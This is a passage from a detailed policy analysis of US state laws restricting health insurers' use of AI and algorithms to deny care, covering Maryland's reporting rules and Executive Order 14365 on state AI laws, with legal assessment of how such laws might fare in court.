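The statistic would have covered only "contested" claims, which the bill defined as those that lacked necessary information or where the provider had not given reasonable access to it. It would therefore have left out a complete claim that an algorithm flagged as medically unnecessary, but included an incomplete claim that AI had only sorted into the right queue. Still, it would have given the public some figures from each insurer, whereas the NAIC survey published only totals.

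Newsom vetoed AB 682 on 6 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB682* (2025). In his veto message, included in the California Legislature's *AB 682 (Ortega)* (2025), he supported transparency but called the bill's reporting requirements "duplicative and conflicting". He pointed to SB 306, another Becker bill, which he had just signed. As Newsom described it, SB 306 requires insurers to submit data on which services need prior authorization, and regulators will use the data to list services that should not need it. The data he described would not duplicate a count of denials involving AI. The Department of Managed Health Care also expected to spend more than $3 million a year on AB 682 once it was running.

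SB 306 may protect more patients from automated denials than AB 682 would have, because it will eliminate some of the requests that software could deny. The Source on Healthcare's *California Legislative Beat* reports that insurers will have to drop prior authorization for services they approve at least 90% of the time.

Health insurers, not technology companies, were the main opponents of both bills, which the legislature had passed almost unanimously. Newsom's two veto messages don't support the lobbyist Chris Micheli's theory that the governor wants to protect tax revenue from technology companies, though it may explain some of his other vetoes.

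### Illinois

The Illinois law of 2024 lets only a "clinical peer" make an adverse determination based on medical necessity and bars insurers from relying solely on an automated process to make one, KFF reports. A clinical peer is generally a provider in the same or a similar specialty. The limit on automation adds little if a peer makes each decision, so it matters mainly when a peer signs a software-generated denial without independently assessing the case. Illinois passed a law on downcoding in 2026.

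### Arizona, Nebraska and Texas in 2025

The next three laws are often grouped together as limits on AI, but they impose different duties. Arizona's does not even mention AI.

| | Arizona HB 2175 | Nebraska LB 77 | Texas SB 815 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | A medical director must "individually review the denial" and use independent judgment | AI "shall not be the sole basis" of a medical denial | An automated system may not make a medical denial "wholly or partly" |
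| Which software | Any, since the rule covers every "other source" of recommendations | "Artificial intelligence-based" algorithms, which the act does not define | Algorithms that use data-based analytics, with or without AI |
| Sponsor | Rep. Julie Willoughby | Sen. Eliot Bostar | Sen. Charles Schwertner |
| Final votes | Senate 29–0, House 53–1 | 46–2 (the state has one chamber) | Senate 30–0, House 116–13 |
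| In force | 1 July 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026 |
| Who may inspect the software | The act does not say | Department of Insurance, at any time | Insurance commissioner, at any time |

The **Arizona** House voted 58–0 for a version of *House Bill 2175* (2025) that banned AI denials in cases involving medical judgment. In those cases, AI "may not be used to deny a claim or a prior authorization". A health care provider who denied a claim without individually reviewing it would have committed unprofessional conduct. The Senate replaced this text. Under the enacted version, the medical director must review each denial and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

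Supporters continued to describe Arizona's law as an AI law. In the Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims*, Willoughby calls it a step "to halt the use of AI in medical decision-making". The law still allows that use, because a medical director may consider a program's output as long as the director does not rely on it alone.

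But leaving the word "AI" out of the Arizona law had some advantages. The law applies equally to a fixed list, a machine-learning model and a nurse working from a script, so Cigna can say that PxDx is not AI and it would make no difference there. Arizona already required a medical director to make and sign any denial of prior authorization on medical grounds, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* summary, so the new duties were individual review and independent judgment. The new duties also cover claims for care the patient has already received, which is where Cigna used PxDx. A law that never mentions AI may also be harder for the federal government to attack as AI regulation.

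The Senate's rewrite removed the risk that a doctor would face a finding of unprofessional conduct. That risk might have mattered, because it would have given doctors a personal reason to refuse to sign in bulk.

**Nebraska** put its AI clause in a much larger law on prior authorization. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) sets deadlines, bans prior authorization for emergency care and makes most approvals last at least a year. It also says AI cannot be the sole basis for a denial. This is the weakest of the three main rules, because an insurer needs only one other ground to deny care. But a separate section requires a physician to make every adverse determination in prior authorization, or a clinical peer if the person who requested the care is not a physician.

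That section does not cover claims review. If an insurer in Nebraska used a PxDx-style list to deny claims after treatment, the physician requirement would not apply, and the sole-basis rule would apply only if a fixed list counts as "artificial intelligence-based". LB 77 might therefore not restrict the program that did most to inspire such laws, though other Nebraska law might.

The act also bars insurers and their contractors from rewarding or penalizing reviewers according to how many denials they issue or uphold. AI laws mostly don't address reviewers' incentives. But the ban covers only incentives tied to the number of denials, so Nebraska might still allow a target like the one UnitedHealth allegedly set for naviHealth staff, which concerned the length of nursing-home stays.

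Insurers could accept these rules. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law* praised the insurer's work on the bill with the state's hospital and medical associations. In Rhode Island, by contrast, insurers opposed a 2025 bill to restrict AI in coverage denials, and it passed only one chamber. A rule against using AI as the sole basis for a denial probably costs an insurer little if its doctors already sign every denial.

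**Texas** has the strictest wording, though legislators weakened it before passage. The committee version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) barred insurers from using an automated system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" an adverse determination. When a physician had ordered the care, a Texas-licensed physician in the same or a similar specialty would have had to decide the case. Insurers would also have had to state in each explanation of benefits, the notice that tells a patient what the plan paid, whether and how they had used AI.

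None of those provisions survived. The final version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) prohibits automated systems only from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly," and it permits algorithms for administrative support and fraud detection.

The scope of the ban depends on how "partly" is read. The final text defines an automated decision system as one that uses data to "make, suggest, or recommend" decisions, so one could argue that a system has partly made a denial when a doctor follows its recommendation. The drafting history suggests otherwise, because legislators removed a proposed ban on suggesting and recommending. The Texas Medical Association told doctors in its *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) that a trained and qualified human reviewer must make the determination, which is consistent with either reading.

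### One denial under five laws

Suppose a patient in a fully insured plan needs a spinal MRI. The insurer's program, trained on past requests, recommends a denial because it finds no record of physical therapy. The therapy notes are on page 30 of a fax that the program misread. A company doctor with the right license and specialty accepts the recommendation in ten seconds without opening the record, and the insurer denies the scan.

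If the program had sent the denial by itself, all five laws would forbid it. Because a doctor clicked "agree", whether the denial is allowed depends on the state. The table also shows the result if there had been no therapy and the doctor had read the whole record before agreeing with the program. These are interpretations of the laws' wording, and a regulator or court could disagree.

| Law | Doctor agrees without opening the record | Doctor reads the record, then agrees |
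|---|---|---|
| California | Illegal | Legal, if the tool meets the other standards |
| Illinois | Unclear | Legal |
| Arizona | Illegal | Legal |
| Nebraska | Unclear | Legal |
| Texas | Illegal only if a recommendation counts as "partly" making the denial | The same |

California and Arizona give the clearest protection because they regulate what the doctor does. California requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, and Arizona bars the doctor from relying only on the AI program.

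In Nebraska, the patient could argue that the program was in effect the sole basis of the denial because the doctor added nothing to it. The insurer could answer that a licensed physician made the decision, as the act requires. The act sets rules for the physician's license, training and supervision, but it does not require the physician to read the patient's records before the first denial. It requires that only on appeal, and few patients appeal. The Illinois law raises a similar question about whether a clinical peer who agrees with the program in ten seconds has made the determination.

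In Texas the answer is the same in both columns because the law regulates the software's role, not the doctor's effort. Under a strict reading, the law forbids a denial that a doctor considered carefully if a program recommended it first, while a loose reading allows the ten-second denial, at least under this provision. Legislators seem to have wanted neither result. The strict reading could also make reviews worse if it stopped insurers from using software that directs doctors to the relevant page.

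Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person to sign off on the software's decisions but would not specify what that means. This criticism is fair for Nebraska's law but less so for California's and Arizona's, which describe the review, although neither sets a minimum time or requires the doctor to record what they read.

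Insurers' complaint about a patchwork of state rules also looks weaker when the laws are compared. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, a trade group for nonprofit insurers, said that dealing with differing state and federal laws takes time away from patients' access to care. But an insurer whose doctors read the record before every medical denial would meet the central requirement in California, Arizona and Nebraska, and in Illinois if those doctors were clinical peers. Texas is an exception if the word "partly" in its law covers AI recommendations. The states also differ on disclosure and paperwork, but those differences seem manageable for companies that already adapt their policies to each state.

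### Enforcement and guidance

Regulators will have to settle many of these questions, and the laws give some of them more power to do so than others. Nebraska's Department of Insurance may audit an insurer's automated system at any time and may hire an outside firm to do the audit. An outside firm could be useful, since a state insurance department may employ few people who can test a machine-learning model. The Nebraska Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that the bill as introduced, including its requirements unrelated to AI, would cost about $543,000 in its first year.

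LB 77 sets no specific penalty for violating its AI clause. But if an insurer misses a deadline for answering a request, the act treats the care as approved. That is a much better incentive than the possibility of an audit, because it works without an investigation. Legislators could have used the same remedy for a denial that no physician reviewed.

In Texas, the commissioner may inspect an insurer's use of automated systems at any time, but SB 815 does not expressly grant new authority to write rules, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. Audits and disputes may therefore determine what "partly" means, unless the commissioner can settle it under existing powers.

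Arizona's regulator has issued guidance on medical denials in Regulatory Bulletin 2025-06, but it covers a different law, HB 2054. From 26 September 2025, that law ended the requirement that a medical director physically sign each denial of prior authorization. Insurers must still keep internal records of which director was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. Nine months later, the other 2025 law added a duty to review the case. This is a sensible exchange if insurers comply, but the records described in the bulletin would show who was responsible for a denial, not whether that person reviewed the case.

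SB 1120 lets California's regulators issue guidance on insurers' AI without the state's usual rulemaking procedure, but it ties that power to new federal rules or guidance on the subject. The state can still enforce the law without issuing guidance. West Hawaii Today reported in January 2025 that the Department of Managed Health Care is responsible for enforcement. The Department of Insurance oversees the insurers under its jurisdiction.

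Patients will seldom know that software played a part in a denial, which makes it hard for them to help with enforcement. Nebraska requires insurers to tell the regulator, every provider in their network, every member and the public if they use AI in utilization review. A patient would not learn from this general notice whether AI had a role in her own denial. The Texas committee's version would have given patients that information, but the final law does not. In California, a patient could ask for the insurer's written policies, which would describe the tool but not her case.

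Her doctor has a better chance of finding out. In California, the denial letter gives the doctor a direct phone number for the professional responsible for the decision. In Nebraska, the doctor has three business days after the notice to ask to discuss the case with the physician who made the decision. In either conversation, the doctor could mention the therapy notes on page 30.

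## Maryland: limits on AI and quarterly reports on denials

California's legislature passed a bill requiring insurers to report how many denials involved AI, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Maryland has required a similar count since October 2025, under the same law that restricts what the software may do. Washington and Utah added their own reporting requirements in 2026. Maryland does not appear to have published its AI count yet, but it has unusually detailed figures on denials in general.

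The law is HB 820, whose lead sponsor was Delegate Terri Hill. It passed the House 135–0 and the Senate 47–0, according to the bill history in the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025). Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, signed the bill on 20 May 2025.

### What HB 820 requires

The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) binds insurers, health maintenance organizations, dental plans and anyone else offering health coverage that the state regulates. It also binds contractors that carry out utilization review for insurers, known as private review agents, and those that run drug coverage, known as pharmacy benefit managers. An insurer has the same duties when it works through a contractor, so it could not just blame a company like naviHealth. Including pharmacy benefit managers matters because drugs account for more than half of the adverse decisions Maryland records.

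Much of the rest follows California's SB 1120. A tool may not rely solely on a group dataset, discriminate unlawfully or harm a patient. It must base its determinations on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the doctor has described or other relevant information in the record. Read literally, the "or" would let a tool use the history and ignore what the doctor described. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, since the rule is meant to focus on individual circumstances.

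HB 820 also says that software "may not deny, delay or modify health care services". This changed less than it seems to. Mary Kwei, in *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, slides by an associate insurance commissioner, notes that Maryland has long let only physicians make adverse decisions. The physician must be board certified or eligible in the specialty concerned and have actual clinical experience of the treatment. (A panel of reviewers can also decide, if it includes such a physician.)

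Maryland insurers may use AI to approve requests and pay claims, but not to deny them on grounds of medical necessity, Louis Butler told a state workgroup in *Definitions of Terms used by the MIA*. Butler runs the appeals unit of the Maryland Insurance Administration (MIA), the state's regulator. Maryland's regulators have thus settled a question that California's statute leaves open.

The spinal MRI denial that a company doctor made in ten seconds, on a program's advice, is probably illegal in Maryland. Under HB 820, the software must not "replace the role" of the clinician, and a doctor who only clicks "agree" has arguably let it do that. The patient's case would be easier in California, because its law expressly requires the doctor to review and consider the patient's history and HB 820 does not.

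Maryland's rules on denial letters would help her. An insurer must give the specific facts and reasoning behind a medical denial, and cannot just write "not medically necessary". Her insurer would have to write that the record showed no physical therapy, and her doctor could respond by pointing to page 30. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 848* (2025), which Moore signed on the same day as HB 820, added a requirement for a notice in bold print at the top of the letter, stating that it is a denial and that the patient may appeal. The bill also replaced the responsible doctor's name with a unique identifier, which is less useful to the patient but would still let a regulator count how many denials one doctor signs.

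HB 820 requires insurers to review an AI tool's performance, use and outcomes at least every three months and revise it if necessary, while California's law requires reviews only "periodically". Neither state makes insurers publish the results.

Like California's law, HB 820 bars insurers from using patient data beyond its "intended and stated purpose", consistent with the federal health privacy law of 1996. This might stop an insurer from training a new model on records that doctors sent for an authorization, unless the insurer had stated that purpose. The act does not say to whom an insurer must state the purpose.

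The commissioner may inspect the tools, and insurers must file written policies on how they use and oversee them. Violations can lead to misdemeanor charges, fines, restitution to patients or the loss of an insurer's certificate, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

### What insurers must report, and what happens when denials rise

Each quarter, insurers send the commissioner their number of members, their adverse decisions by type of service, and the appeals they received and how those ended. HB 820 also requires them to report whether "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" was used in making each adverse decision.

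HB 848 added a requirement that insurers explain large increases in adverse decisions. If an insurer's adverse decisions for one type of service grow by 10% or more in a calendar year, or 25% or more in three, the insurer must describe any changes in its care management that contributed, any other known reasons, and how it investigated the causes. The commissioner may use the reports as the basis for an examination, which is a formal inspection of the insurer.

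These thresholds apply to each insurer separately, but statewide totals illustrate their odd effects. Between 2023 and 2024, adverse decisions on home health care rose from 120 to 132, or 10%, while those on drugs rose by 1,748, or 2.8%. An insurer with the first pattern would have to explain the increase, but one with the second would not. An insurer could also increase denials by 7% every year and never reach either threshold. And because the thresholds don't adjust for membership, an insurer that gained 10% more members could trigger the requirement without becoming any stricter.

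Moore signed HB 1563 on 28 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. It keeps these duties and also requires the commissioner's annual summary to include denials of post-acute care, including admissions to skilled nursing and inpatient rehabilitation facilities. Until now, Maryland has put inpatient rehabilitation in the same category as ordinary physical therapy, so nobody could have used its data to spot denial rates like those the Senate subcommittee found.

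The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1563* (2026) also lets the commissioner examine an insurer that shows a pattern of denials connected with emergency departments. The insurer must hand over all its documents on those decisions, including any held by a private review agent. The commissioner can send the decisions to an independent reviewer at the insurer's expense. The bill originally would have banned insurers from denying emergency-room coverage solely because the patient turned out not to have had an emergency, but the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-14* (2026) does not list that ban among the changes.

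Independent review is the best part of HB 1563. A reviewer who took a random sample of all denials, not just appealed ones, could estimate how often the insurer was wrong. Unfortunately, the bill limits this review to emergency care, where insurers reported only 61 adverse decisions in 2024.

### The figures for 2023 and 2024

The latest annual figures, from the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law 2024 Report* (2025), predate the AI count. In Maryland, a "grievance" is an appeal to the insurer, and a "complaint" is a further appeal to the state.

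| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | 109,123 | 111,426 |
| Grievances | 10,577 | 11,526 |
| Grievances in which the insurer reversed its decision | 5,271 | 5,752 |
| Grievances in which the insurer modified its decision | 388 | 420 |
| Complaints the state investigated | 317 | 395 |
| Complaints that ended in a reversal or change | 221 | 264 |

Patients and doctors who appealed to the insurer in 2024 were at least partly successful 54% of the time, but so few appealed that appeals changed only about 5.5% of adverse decisions. Two-thirds of the complaints that the state investigated ended with a better result for the patient. In 145 of those 264 cases, the insurer reversed its decision during the investigation.

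Drugs made up 57% of adverse decisions in 2024, dental care 15%, and laboratory tests and scans 14%. Adverse decisions on mental health grew fastest, from 652 to 1,627.

Five companies issued about 85% of the adverse decisions. The table adds Kaiser for comparison.

| Insurer (2024) | Members at year's end | Adverse decisions | Grievances | Reversed by the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CareFirst BlueChoice | 412,260 | 27,754 | 3,612 | 51.5% |
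| Cigna Health and Life | 164,481 | 26,388 | 835 | 49.1% |
| UnitedHealthcare Insurance | 319,337 | 19,706 | 1,452 | 57.9% |
| CareFirst of Maryland | 32,692 | 12,162 | 1,389 | 62.6% |
| Group Hospitalization and Medical Services | 30,523 | 9,065 | 1,181 | 56.3% |
| Kaiser Foundation Health Plan | 184,847 | 1,963 | 206 | 24.3% |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking insurers. CareFirst of Maryland reported more than one denial for every three members, a rate so high that the denial and membership columns may not cover the same people. Kaiser's own doctors treat most of its members, so it has less need to refuse what they order. Some of the reporting also looks inconsistent. Aetna Health reported more grievances (246) than adverse decisions (178) in 2024. A few of those grievances may concern denials from 2023, but it seems more likely that Aetna counted some appeals against other kinds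 of refusal.

Maryland's AI limits and reporting requirements apply only to health plans that the state regulates. In 2024, about 17% of Marylanders under 65 were covered by such plans, down from 43% in 1998.

### What a count of AI denials could show

The data show large differences between insurers. In 2024, Cigna issued 4,173 of the state's 4,565 adverse decisions on physical, occupational and speech therapy, though it had about 8% of the members. UnitedHealthcare Insurance, with nearly twice as many members, issued 22. Cigna's therapy denials led to 15 grievances, or about one for every 280 denials, compared with roughly one for every ten across all insurers and services.

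A system like PxDx would be expected to produce many denials of low-cost claims, and hardly anyone would appeal them. But the same numbers could come from an outside contractor with strict visit limits or from a difference in how Cigna counts. A regulator can use the figures only to decide where to investigate.

In its present form, the AI count probably can't narrow down the explanations. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* has a single box for the number of adverse decisions in which the insurer used AI, an algorithm or other software. The form doesn't break that number down by service, so if Cigna entered 4,000, nobody outside the company would know whether those were the therapy denials.

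The lack of a comparison group is a worse problem. Suppose an insurer handles 200,000 requests in a quarter, denies 10,000 and reports that it used software in 6,000 of the denials. That sounds as if software causes most denials. But the same report is consistent with both of these situations:

| | Requests reviewed with software | Denied | Other requests | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software makes no difference | 120,000 | 6,000 (5%) | 80,000 | 4,000 (5%) |
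| Requests reviewed with software fare worse | 60,000 | 6,000 (10%) | 140,000 | 4,000 (3%) |

To tell the two situations apart, the state would need to know how many requests the software helped to approve, but the form does not cover approvals. Even in the second situation, the software might not be at fault if the insurer used it mainly for expensive scans that doctors often order unnecessarily. The state could check by comparing how often appeals reverse denials made with and without the software, but the form does not show which appealed denials involved software.

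HB 820 defines AI but not "algorithm" or "other software tool", and the reporting form defines none of the three terms, so insurers could count the same denials differently. One insurer might count every denial in which a program read the fax, and report 9,500 out of 10,000. Another with identical systems might count only the denials a program recommended, and report 500. An insurer that believes its doctors make every decision might report zero. Comparing these numbers would be worse than having none, because the most candid insurer would appear to rely on software the most.

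Changes within one company should be more informative, as long as it keeps the same definition. If an insurer's AI count jumped from 500 to 3,000 in the same year that its scan denials rose by 30%, the commissioner would have a good reason to open an examination and ask what the new program does. The law also lets her design the form, so she could probably define the terms and ask for a breakdown by service without new legislation.

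The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 795* (2026), introduced by Delegate Wu and two colleagues, would have gone further by requiring human review of grievances over denials made with AI, and reports on those grievances. Wu withdrew it on 23 February 2026, less than three weeks after introducing it, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

### Insurers, hospitals and doctors

The League of Life and Health Insurers of Maryland, the insurers' trade group, supported HB 820 with amendments. According to Alston & Bird, it testified that "no carriers ever make an adverse decision with an artificial intelligence system". If that is true, the ban did not require its members to change their practices. The league opposed HB 697, a separate 2025 bill on reporting the use of AI in adverse decisions, but HB 820 imposed a reporting duty on insurers.

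The Maryland Hospital Association's *House Bill 820* (2025) testimony expressed "strong support" for the bill and pointed to its requirement that tools use each patient's own medical history. MedChi, the state medical society, also supported the bill in its *House Bill 820* (2025) testimony.

The agreement did not last. In March 2026 Hill returned with HB 1385, a bill on human evaluation of AI. Psychologists supported it, and MedChi and the dentists wanted amendments. The League of Life and Health Insurers of Maryland opposed it, arguing in *House Bill 1385* (2026) that HB 820 already requires people to make the final decisions. The regulator's summary for 2026 does not list the bill among the health insurance laws, so it seems to have failed.

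Hospitals now want much broader data. In a July letter to the state workgroup on rising denials, the Maryland Hospital Association (2026) said that the dollar value of denied hospital care rose by 47%, or about $166 million, between 2019 and 2024. It argued that medical-necessity denials are only a fraction of the total, and asked the state to collect data on administrative and partial denials too. Hospitals have money at stake, but their point is sound, because an insurer could reclassify refusals into a category it doesn't have to report.

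The association also complained that audit vendors working for Medicaid managed care companies issue "algorithm-based denials". The insurance commissioner can do little about these denials because her jurisdiction over Medicaid covers only delayed payments.

The Maryland Health Care Commission, another state agency, has proposed collecting data on all claims outside ERISA plans, including denied ones. These data could supply part of the missing comparison group if insurers also had to mark the claims on which they used software.

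### First reports and enforcement

Insurers had to file their first AI counts by 30 January 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*. Three more quarterly deadlines have passed since. The Maryland Insurance Administration's public *Appeals and Grievances Power BI Dashboard* breaks down denials by year, insurer and service, but lists no view for AI.

There is no sign yet of a penalty under HB 820 or an examination under HB 1563. Kwei's slides from the summer mention no violations. According to the slides, Maryland is helping to test an NAIC tool for examining insurers' AI systems, which might give the state's inspectors a better idea of what to ask.

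The workgroup on rising denials was due to send legislators its recommendations by 1 December 2026, a year later than first planned, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Adverse Decisions Workgroup Draft Work Plan* (2026). The administration also plans to add AI use to its annual report, apparently starting with the one on 2025, due this month. Because the duty began in October 2025, the first figures would cover only three months. The new post-acute categories will follow in December 2027, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Agenda* for a workgroup meeting.

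## Trump's executive order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. By then six states had passed laws on insurers' use of AI. Two days later, Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025) noted that many such state efforts could conflict with the order.

The order does not mention insurance or health care. Whether it threatens laws like California's or Maryland's depends on how federal agencies carry it out. A year later, they have done much less than Trump asked.

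### What Trump told the agencies to do

The text in the Federal Register (2025) sets a goal, a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI", and assigns tasks to several agencies.

Section 3 tells the attorney general to create a Justice Department AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that goal. Its lawyers may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. Conflict with Trump's policy determines which laws the lawyers look at, but a court would need a separate legal reason to strike one down.

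Section 4 requires the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list must include laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs" and laws that may force AI developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. An insurer that uses an AI review tool is presumably a deployer, so Commerce could try to list the laws that require Maryland's quarterly count of AI denials or Nebraska's public notice. The order does not define "onerous" or "AI law".

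Section 5 ties federal funding to state AI laws. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD) pays states to extend high-speed internet. As far as federal law allows, Commerce must make states with listed laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment funds", roughly the money left over once a state has paid for its networks. Other agencies must consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants. To qualify for those grants, a state would have to avoid passing a conflicting law or, if it already has one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts.

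Under section 6, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 7 requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which it enforces, overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs.

Finally, under section 8, two White House advisers are to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The bill must exempt state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centers, and a state's own purchase and use of AI. The last exemption might protect AI rules that a state writes into its Medicaid contracts. None of the named exemptions covers private insurers, although the order allows for others.

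These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, though press accounts often describe them as limits on the whole order. The order would therefore allow the task force to challenge even a child-safety law. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Most people would call a limit on insurance denials consumer protection, but the order itself contains no promise not to target consumer protection laws.

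### The administration's reasons

Trump's main argument is that regulation could make the country lose its race with foreign adversaries. He wrote that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups. He also objected that some states regulate beyond their borders and that some make companies build ideological bias into their models. His example of bias was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently.

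At the signing, Trump said that companies need a "central source of approval". "They can't go to California, New York and various other places," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. That objection is stronger against licensing rules than against laws like those of Nebraska and Texas, which let a regulator inspect a tool already in use.

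The point about start-ups applies to some extent in health insurance. A small company that sells a review tool to insurers in 30 states might have to satisfy 30 sets of inspectors, which a large vendor such as Optum can afford more easily. But most of the argument fits developers of general-purpose AI much better than insurers, because whether an insurer's doctor reads a patient's chart before refusing a scan has no obvious bearing on competition with foreign adversaries.

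The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's AI policy, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections, such as child safety and transparency, from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Most of the insurer laws would probably survive that test. California's ban on tools that discriminate "directly or indirectly" is the most at risk, because it resembles what Trump disliked in Colorado's law.

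### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but only if it comes from the Constitution itself, a treaty, a statute passed by Congress, or a regulation that an agency issued under powers Congress gave it. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Trump can use one to tell the attorney general which cases to bring, but he can't use it to make Nebraska's LB 77 unenforceable.

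According to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a state law on the Commerce Department's list would stay in force until the Justice Department sued and a court granted an injunction, which could take months or years.

Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the order may be unconstitutional and that a challenge "would be very likely to succeed". She said the power to preempt state law generally belongs to Congress, which had twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined. One of those times was in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a bill (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). Those refusals could count against Trump in court. When the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing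 steel mills in 1952, it took into account that Congress had earlier declined to give the government that power.

The administration can reasonably reply that the order does not preempt any state law. A president may ask his lawyers to sue, his Commerce Department to publish an opinion and Congress to pass a law. The order tells officials to act "consistent with applicable law". A state that challenged it today would struggle to show injury, and a judge might well dismiss the case as premature.

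This reply is much weaker for the funding conditions, because an agency could withhold a grant without first persuading a court. So Shachar is probably right about a state that sues after losing funding, but probably too optimistic about a challenge to the whole order.

### How an insurer law would fare in court

Suppose the task force sued over a state law that combined the main rules states have passed so far. The law would require doctors to decide medical denials, prohibit denials based solely on software, ban tools that discriminate, and require insurers to report their use of AI.

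To argue that a state law conflicts with a federal statute, the government would need a statute that the state law contradicts, and Congress has passed none on private insurers' use of AI. ERISA, the most obvious candidate, leaves the regulation of insurers to the states. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that gave patients an independent doctor's opinion when their own doctor and their health plan disagreed about medical necessity. A state rule about who first decides medical necessity looks similar. Federal rules also require human review of denials in Medicare Advantage, so it would be odd to argue that federal policy forbids it.

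The McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945 further helps the states by preventing courts from reading a general federal law to override a state law that regulates "the business of insurance". It also applies the FTC Act to insurance only where states do not regulate the business themselves, so section 7 of the order may be of little use against a state law governing insurers.

The government could answer that judging medical need is not "the business of insurance". It could cite a 1982 case about an antitrust exemption, in which the Supreme Court held that an insurer's use of a peer-review committee fell outside that phrase. But the Illinois case is more recent and much closer to the laws at issue here, because it concerned a state law on disputes between insurers and patients.

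**Interstate commerce.** States may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. The insurer laws apply to the plans each state regulates, wherever the company is based. The dropped Texas proposal to require a Texas-licensed physician for some denials would have been easier to challenge in court because it favored locally licensed reviewers.

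An insurer with one national system might change it everywhere to satisfy California. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California pork law merely because it affected how farmers in other states raised pigs. Congress also agreed to state regulation of insurance in the McCarran–Ferguson Act, which makes it even harder to argue that a state insurance law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce.

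Disclosure rules like Nebraska's and Maryland's are more open to a free speech challenge than a rule that a doctor must make the decision, which regulates what an insurer does rather than what it says. But courts usually allow governments to require plain factual disclosures from businesses, and these are about as plain as such disclosures get. A vague term such as "algorithm" could cause trouble for Maryland if an insurer faced a fine for miscounting, but the insurer's complaint would be more about fair warning than speech.

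**Spending conditions** are the most dangerous route for the states, because the federal government can make it expensive to keep an insurer law without having to show that the law is invalid. A governor might agree not to enforce a limit on AI denials to avoid losing hundreds of millions of dollars. The law would remain on the books, but insurers would ignore it.

Federal agencies can attach only conditions that Congress has authorized to the money they give states, states must know the terms when they accept it, and the conditions must relate to the program's purpose. Trump's order tries to meet the last requirement by having the Commerce Department explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband networks. That might be plausible for a law that discouraged data centers, but it is very hard to see how requiring a doctor to read a patient's chart would slow broadband construction.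 A condition on a discretionary health grant would be more closely related to insurers, so states should probably worry more about those grants than about broadband funding.

### What the agencies have done

| Section | Task | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| 4 | Commerce list of onerous laws | 11 March 2026 | No sign of publication |
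| 5 | Commerce notice on broadband funds | 11 March 2026 | No known decision against a state over an AI law |
| 5 | Review of other grants | No date | No known decision against a state over an AI law |
| 6 | FCC proceeding on disclosure | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due |
| 7 | FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, apparently not final |
| 8 | Proposal for Congress | No date | Framework published in March 2026 |

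Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that three steps, including the Commerce list and the FTC statement, were more than a month overdue. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) wrote that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

The missing Commerce list has held up other parts of the order. The broadband notice is supposed to exclude states on the list, and the FCC's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes it. The Institute for Law & AI had expected the list to include Colorado's law, which Trump had used as an example, but Colorado has since rewritten that law.

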